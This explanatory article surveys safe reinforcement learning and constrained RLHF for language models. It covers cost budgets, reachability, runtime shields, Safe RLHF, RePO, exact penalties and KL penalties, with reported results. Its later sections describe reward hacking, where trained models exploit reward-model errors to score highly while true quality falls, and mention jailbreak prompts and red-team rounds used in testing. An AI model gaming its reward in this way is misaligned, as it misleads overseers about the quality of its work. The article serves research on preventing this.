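The designer now chooses the threshold τ_t, which may vary over time. A threshold at each step does not by itself keep the total low, because an agent that may incur 0.1 at every step can accumulate 100 over 1,000 steps.

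Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how limits on totals and limits on steps are related. They define a remaining budget η that starts at b and changes after each step:

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ

Without discounting, γ is 1 and η is the remaining budget. If no action's cost exceeds η, the total cost never exceeds the original budget. A limit on every run is therefore a special case of a limit at every step, with the remaining budget as the threshold. With discounting, dividing by γ increases η because later costs count for less.

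A limit on the expected total cost is provably the same as requiring the expected cost at each step to be no more than the expected remaining budget. But that threshold depends on the policy's average cost so far, so a designer cannot specify it before choosing a policy. Limiting the average at each step also still allows rare high costs, since an expected cost of 0.01 at some step may mean a cost of 1 in one run out of 100.

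The survey also covers chance constraints, which here limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Because these are hard to solve directly, researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This is safe because every run that enters an unsafe state contains at least one unsafe step, so if the expected number is at most 0.05, no more than 5% of runs contain any. But it can be much too strict. If a robot that strays into a crowd takes 20 steps to get out, the substitute allows this in only 0.25% of runs, although the designer would have accepted 5%.

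About half of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list use the ordinary limit on expected cost. These are usually designed to make the agent safe only once training has finished, while methods with limits at every step are typically designed to keep it safe during training too. Wachi and colleagues consider the methods with per-step limits promising because they are easier to handle in theory and in practice, but note that stricter constraints usually reduce reward.

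### When the limit is zero

If no violation is acceptable, most of these distinctions no longer matter. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that, with probability one, no step incurs a cost. Ganai and colleagues therefore write a strict safety requirement as an ordinary limit on expected cost, set at zero. This is the strongest case for saying that a constraint removes the tuning, because the designer has no budget, tail level or probability to choose.

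A tolerance of zero is also easier to learn than a small positive one. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, by Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several machines, some of which can cause damage. If the agent tolerates no damage, it stops using any machine that has caused some. It never discards a safe machine, and each unsafe machine causes damage at most once. A machine that causes damage 1% of the time takes 100 uses on average to identify.

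If the designer tolerates damage in, say, 5% of uses, one accident doesn't show that a machine is unsafe, so the agent has to collect more evidence. The designer then chooses three numbers: the tolerance, a margin below it that separates clearly safe machines from unsafe ones, and an acceptable chance of discarding a safe machine by mistake. Even with zero tolerance, the agent learns that a machine is unsafe only by causing damage with it. Zero tolerance would also lead the agent to eventually discard every route in a town where any route might produce a close pass.

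A zero limit is useful only if the agent can recognise irrecoverable states, from which it can no longer avoid a violation. *Reachability methods* find these states. The designer gives every state a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and makes the margin negative where the agent has failed. The method then calculates the lowest margin the agent will reach from each state if it acts as safely as possible. If that margin is at least zero, the agent can stay safe.

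According to Ganai and colleagues, the original methods for this approach require a known model of the environment and solve the problem on a grid of states. With ten grid points for each variable, a system with six variables needs a million points, and one with twelve needs a trillion. Newer methods learn from data instead. One of these tries to reduce the worst future violation when the agent can't avoid violations altogether. Ganai and colleagues object that the agent may then commit any number of smaller violations, because these don't change the worst one.

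Randomness is a harder problem, because in many states even the safest policy has some chance of failure. Ganai and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with φ, the probability that the safest policy will still violate the constraint. Their objective weights the return by 1 − φ and subtracts the safety cost weighted by φ. With φ = 0.1, the return has a weight of 0.9 and the cost has a weight of 0.1. These weights still trade return against safety cost, at a rate nobody chose, and multiplying every reward by ten would change the balance.

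### A safety value that caps the reward

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* combines reachability with reward without using a cost budget. For each action, the program estimates the future reward and the lowest safety margin the agent will reach afterwards. At each step of the calculation, it uses the smaller of these two values. If an action leads to failure, its safety value is negative, and no amount of reward can offset it.

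The cap causes trouble if it also applies in safe states, where it would hide differences in reward. The researchers therefore multiply the safety margin by a large number, K. In their theory, K is large enough if

K ≥ (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ)

R_max is the largest reward per step, and δ is the smallest safety value that the safe policies maintain. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. Like a sufficiently large penalty, K has to grow with the scale of the reward, but the designer needs only a lower bound. If δ is close to zero, that bound becomes very large.

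The researchers tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated control tasks in which an adversary tried to push the agent into failure. They compared it with other methods, including two Lagrangian methods and a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions. The cost limit was zero. Each cell in the table below gives the average return, with the average cost in brackets, from 300 test runs for each of five trained agents.

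| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO with a multiplier | SAC with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 on every task. It gave up some reward on the half-cheetah but earned the most on the other two tasks in the table. PPO's average cost on the half-cheetah was large, and the spread between trained agents was even larger, so at least one of them probably failed badly.

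These results are strong, but 0.03 is still above zero, and the researchers acknowledge that the strict guarantee does not hold with neural networks. A very large K can also make training numerically unstable, so in practice they use trial and error to set it as high as training allows. The designer no longer chooses how much harm to accept, but still has to tune K.

### Turning a budget into a threshold for each action

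Many tasks have no policy with zero risk, so a positive budget remains necessary. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a way to enforce one while the agent is in use. The method, called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), checks each action before the agent takes it. The threshold is

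τ_t = (remaining budget / remaining steps) × g

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action has an estimated cost above τ_t, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

For example, suppose a car has a cost budget of 10 for 100 steps and g is 1. The threshold starts at 0.1 and stays there if the car incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step. If the car's total cost after 50 steps is only 2, the threshold rises to 8/50, or 0.16. It can fall below 0.1 only if some actions cost more than the shield estimated. If the cost estimates are right and a sufficiently safe action is always available, no action can cost more than the remaining budget, so the total stays within 10.

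Dividing the budget evenly across steps suits costs that vary gradually, like the proximity measure used in the tests. It works badly when each violation costs exactly 1. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the threshold stays below 1 for the first 90 steps, so the shield blocks every violation. Unless g is below 1, the shield then allows one violation at each of the last ten steps, which could use up the whole budget that the designer meant to spread over the run.

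Tomashevskiy tested the shield in four driving simulations: merging, motorway driving, an intersection and a racetrack. Each had four levels of change in traffic density and behaviour. The same trained policy drove with and without the shield. On average, the shield reduced the collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The reduction ranged from 83.8% to 96.3% across the four simulations.

The benefit was much less clear in the merging task with the most changeable traffic, which is the kind of setting the method is meant for. The rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The only comparison was with an unshielded policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threshold based on the budget works better than a fixed one. The reported measures, which cover collisions, proximity and distance, also don't show how much the shield slowed the cars down.

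CPSS derives thousands of decisions from one total budget, so nobody has to set them by hand. The designer still has to supply that budget, and now also the factor g and a fallback action.

The shield sharply reduced the proximity risk score in the tests, but in 15 of the 16 settings the minimum distance to other cars or to the edge of the road was smaller with the shield than without it. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the shield intervenes selectively and doesn't force the car to keep more distance than it needs. Someone who considered distance the better measure of danger could conclude that the shielded cars drove less safely.

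### Harms that nobody counted

Limits and penalties both depend on the safety cost, c. If the designer leaves a harm out of c, no limit or penalty weight will account for it. Replacing the average with a tail measure, a strict budget or a threshold at each step doesn't help, because all of them use the same c.

A stricter limit can even increase a harm that the company doesn't count. Suppose the delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp on every trip by the detour and never on the other routes, and the company counts only close passes. With a limit of one close pass per delivery, the robot always takes the walkway and blocks no ramps. If the company tightens the limit to 0.5, its safety record improves, but the robot takes the detour and blocks a ramp on half of its deliveries. With a limit of zero or a penalty weight above 4, the record improves again, but the robot blocks a ramp on every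 delivery.

*A Unified Bellman Operator* acknowledges that safety margins are often hard to specify perfectly outside controlled settings. Wachi and colleagues mention attempts to state constraints in formal logic or ordinary language instead of numbers, and consider ordinary language promising. Writing "do not block ramps" is easier than designing a cost function for it, but someone still has to think of that rule.

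## What has happened when language models were trained with safety constraints?

Researchers can treat a language model as the agent in a CMDP. The state is the prompt and the text written so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Transitions are deterministic because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. Reward and safety cost are usually scores for the whole answer, given only once it is complete.

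No formula measures how helpful or harmful an answer is, so developers usually train language models on human judgments, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model gives each answer a single score, the annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm in each comparison.

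### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. When a user asked how to become a serial killer, for example, annotators marked a detailed answer as more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

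The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harm judgements trained a separate *cost model*. Comparisons alone could not have supported a cost limit. The model turns two scores into a prediction with the formula

P(answer A is more harmful than answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C_A − C_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters here. Scores of 3 and 1 give 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101, so a limit of 2 on a single score would be meaningless.

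Dai and colleagues use the safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point of the cost model's scores. They assign a score of 0 to an imagined answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and train the cost model to score unsafe answers above 0 and safe ones below it. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that the answer is harmful, a score of 2 to 88%, and a score of −3 to about 5%.

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a score of at most 0 for every answer. Because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limit the average score instead and use a Lagrangian method. Their update multiplies λ instead of adding to it:

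λ ← λ × exp(α × λ × (average cost − limit))

Here α is the step size. With α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 above the limit, λ rises by about 5% if it is 1, and by about 22% if it is 4. The program also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not make the updates too big. At λ = 4, helpfulness has a weight of 20% and harm has a weight of 80%.

Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data. They also changed the settings between rounds.

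| Round | Cost limit | Starting multiplier | Step size α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

On the evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human judgments, the final model's gains in Elo rating over Alpaca-7B correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These gains combine the effects of the constraint, the new prompts and three rounds of fresh human labels.

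The safety labels give a limit of 0 a meaning, but the choice of −3 is less clear. The limit applies to the average score, which does not determine how many answers are harmful. The scale of the scores also depends on how the researchers train the cost model. In the second and third rounds they added a term that discourages large scores, positive or negative, so −3 was probably a more demanding limit than it would have been in the first round.

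### Fixed weights against a moving multiplier

Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed penalty on harm, using weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues judged both worse than Safe RLHF.

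This shows that it is easy to choose a poor weight, but not that every fixed weight is worse than Safe RLHF. The search included no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, and one of those might have done better. Safe RLHF's advantage could also come from changing the multiplier during training, which puts more emphasis on reducing harm while the model is unsafe and more on helpfulness afterwards. A fixed weight cannot reproduce that shift, even if it matches the final limit.

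### Successors to Safe RLHF

Researchers still often start from Safe RLHF, although they have since changed most of its parts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset, uses it as a baseline, and *Safe RLHF-V* extends it to models that handle images as well as text. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps a predefined cost limit but builds on a simpler technique that trains the language model directly on people's preferences.

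Other successors change what the limit applies to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high probability, because the average is estimated from a sample and may be wrong. The designer chooses a confidence level as well as a limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes each answer.

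Researchers have also applied constrained training to newer algorithms and to robots. Many developers now use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and scores each relative to the others. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds yes-or-no costs with user-set limits, so nobody has to tune reward weights by hand.

GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which can change the multiplier's effect. Suppose rewards in a group vary by about 100 and costs by about 1. A multiplier of 1 gives the cost almost no influence if the program adds the two before rescaling, but equal influence if it rescales each separately before adding. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that act on camera images and written instructions, also rescales rewards and costs separately, and uses a cost budget to avoid depending on a hand-picked weight.

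*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the Safe RLHF objective, with a user-specified limit, to test a new algorithm. Its language model has only 70 million parameters, a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. Results on such small models may not carry over to the much larger ones the public uses.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

In any CMDP, a policy can meet a limit on average cost despite a few bad runs. The problem is worse in Safe RLHF because safe answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though its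 second answer is harmful.

Two harmful answers with a cost of 5 each and one very safe answer with a cost of −10 also meet the limit, because their average is 0. Using the probability of harm as the cost would reduce this problem. The three answers would then score about 0.99, 0.99 and 0, for an average of 0.66. A very safe answer could offset much less harm, because no cost could fall below 0.

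Peng and colleagues keep the original scale but stop safe answers from earning credit. Their method, RePO, works in three steps:

1. The program sorts each batch of answers into those with costs of 0 or less and those with higher costs.
2. It trains the model on helpfulness alone for the safe answers, and on helpfulness minus λ times cost for the unsafe ones.
3. It raises λ in proportion to the average violation, counting safe answers as 0, until λ reaches a fixed maximum.

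One test started with a model that already met the average limit but gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, whereas training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

They then compared the methods on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a smaller and newer model.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
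|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost far below 0, but the cost model rated almost a quarter of its answers as unsafe. Training with RePO produced more safe answers without reducing the average helpfulness score, which fell slightly with Safe RLHF. However, RePO was trained and evaluated with the same kind of cost model, which favours it. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers as safe, partly because it was used on a different set of prompts.

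RePO sets the limit to 0 for every answer, so the designer does not have to decide how much harm to allow on average. The designer still chooses the step size and the maximum for λ. Because λ never falls, it becomes a fixed penalty weight on violations once it reaches the maximum.

### The return to a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, instead use an exact penalty, which puts a fixed weight λ on any average cost above the limit. They criticise Safe RLHF for ensuring safety only on average, but their own objective also limits only the average cost. They acknowledge this and explain that a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

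They prove that the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most ε, if

λ ≥ R_max / ε

R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards can reach 10 and the designer tolerates an excess of 0.1, λ must be at least 100. The proof assumes that the policy within the limit has a return of at least 0. If returns can be as low as −R_max, the same argument requires λ to be twice as large.

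Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by trying several values, rather than by using the formula, to balance helpfulness and safety. With λ = 30, every answer in their test was safe, but many became less helpful. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, remained unsafe.

In theory, raising the weight of an exact penalty should not reduce helpfulness once the model meets the limit, so noise in the cost estimates is a likely reason for the drop. The program estimates the average cost from small batches, and any batch that appears to exceed the limit triggers a correction with a weight of 30. Pandit and colleagues list the choice of λ as a limitation and say it depends on the task.

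The method removes the step size and the starting multiplier, but the designer must still choose both d and λ, so the tuning objection still applies. Its main advantage is that the optimisation can lead directly to a policy near the limit, whereas a Lagrangian method may guarantee the limit only for an average over many policies.

The other half of their method is a new cost model, trained only on safe and unsafe labels. They tested each part separately, with human judges:

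| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the objective raised the share of safe answers by 6.3 percentage points, while changing only the cost model raised it by 11.3. The cost model, which measures harm, mattered more than the choice between a multiplier and a fixed weight. The prompts came from the researchers' own dataset, which they designed to expose the weaknesses of the old cost model. On 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new method to Safe RLHF in 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half.

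The groups disagree about how accurate the old cost model was. Dai and colleagues reported that their cost models classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of answers correctly. When Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples, it rated 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, and its overall accuracy was 58%. A model with that many false alarms would make any given limit much stricter than it looks.

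Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the harm comparisons. With k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above 0. In their example with five answers, one safe answer scores −0.9, but a slightly less safe one scores above 0. In Dai and colleagues' formula, however, every comparison comes with the labels of both answers, so the comparisons don't outnumber the labels. The less safe answer would then score −0.45, which is still on the safe side, so the false alarms may have another cause.

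Dai and colleagues had also tried using a plain safety classifier to supply the costs, and found it much less effective at reducing harm than their own cost model. Pandit and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because the two groups used different training data.

### When the limit has to be found by search

A limit can also keep a language model's training from relying too heavily on the reward model, which only approximates what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how training too far towards a higher score can produce answers that score highly but that people dislike. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

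In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) study rewards that combine several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of quality. Each reward model has a threshold beyond which its score stops being a useful guide. They constrain training so that no score goes past its threshold, and the Lagrange multipliers set the weight of each reward model.

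No law or specification states these thresholds, and a designer cannot measure each one separately because they depend on how strongly the reward models are correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore added a method that searches for the thresholds during a single training run.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives an example of the search without that shortcut. To test the constrained approach with one reward model, the researchers trained several language models to maximise its score. They compared the results with a "gold" model, a second scorer standing in for true human preferences, to find where quality began to fall. They repeated this several times and kept the most cautious threshold. A developer with a reliable gold model could train on it directly, so in practice the search needs human judgements or another imperfect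 substitute. For this kind of constraint, choosing the limit takes at least as much work as trying several penalty weights.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Most RLHF programs already contain another choice between a limit and a weight. They discourage the language model from drifting too far from its starting version, because the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar text. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the drift. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give an answer than the starting model was. The usual objective is

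maximise E[ r ] − β × KL

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution, which is the starting model's probabilities over answers. For a single prompt, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the first has a reward 1 higher, the best policy gives the first answer exp(1/β) times as often as the second.

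| Weight β | Share of the better answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

A developer could instead set a limit of 0.11 on the KL divergence and get the policy in the first row. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change that result, but it makes a weight of 1 produce the policy in the last row. Unlike the delivery robot's penalty, the KL penalty never leaves two policies tied for best, because it rises more and more steeply as the model drifts. So the best policy for the matching β is also the best policy within the limit.

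Researchers have alternated between constraints and penalties. TRPO, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm, constrained each new policy to stay within a set KL divergence of the previous one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, tested a penalty on the divergence instead, with a weight, β, that adjusts after each update. The program doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times a target and halves it if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. The starting value of β hardly matters, but researchers still have to choose the target. In the paper's experiments, this penalty did worse than *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

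RLHF returned to using a KL penalty, but it measures drift from the starting model instead of the previous policy. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this penalty as a way to solve a constrained problem, with the penalty weight β as the Lagrange multiplier. If β stays fixed during training, it is still a weight chosen by hand.

Safe RLHF sets a limit for harm and a fixed penalty weight, β = 0.1, for drift from the starting model. Its objective is divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the weight on harm. This shrinks the weight on helpfulness but leaves the KL penalty on drift unchanged. The penalty's weight relative to helpfulness is therefore β(1 + λ)/2, which rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as λ goes from 1 to 9. If a model exceeds its harm limit for a long time, λ rises, and the model has less room to drift from its starting version toward more helpful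 answers.

According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. *Pixelis* (2026), a system that learns to reason about images, adjusts β with PID control to keep the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20. Nobody has to pick β, but the designers had to choose ten other numbers, including the two ends of that range, three control coefficients, and upper and lower bounds on β. The same control coefficients worked in two kinds of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the designers recommend retuning them for models of other sizes.

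The right amount of drift depends on how much the developer can trust the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that strong optimisation against an imperfect reward model damages true quality once the KL divergence is large. When a program can check the answers, the penalty may be unnecessary. In *AGPO* (2026), researchers at the Chinese retailer JD trained a mathematics model with the penalty weight β set to 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. It solved 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% of the problems in one standard test at the first attempt, so training without a penalty worked slightly better. But without a penalty, performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

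A model can exploit some reward errors despite a KL penalty or a KL limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the penalty does not help when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few answers get scores that are far too high. Suppose the starting model gives one particular useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. If the trained model gives that answer 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 100, while the KL divergence rises by only about 0.08. That is within the limit of 0.11 in the example above, and a penalty weight of 1 would subtract only about 0.08 points.
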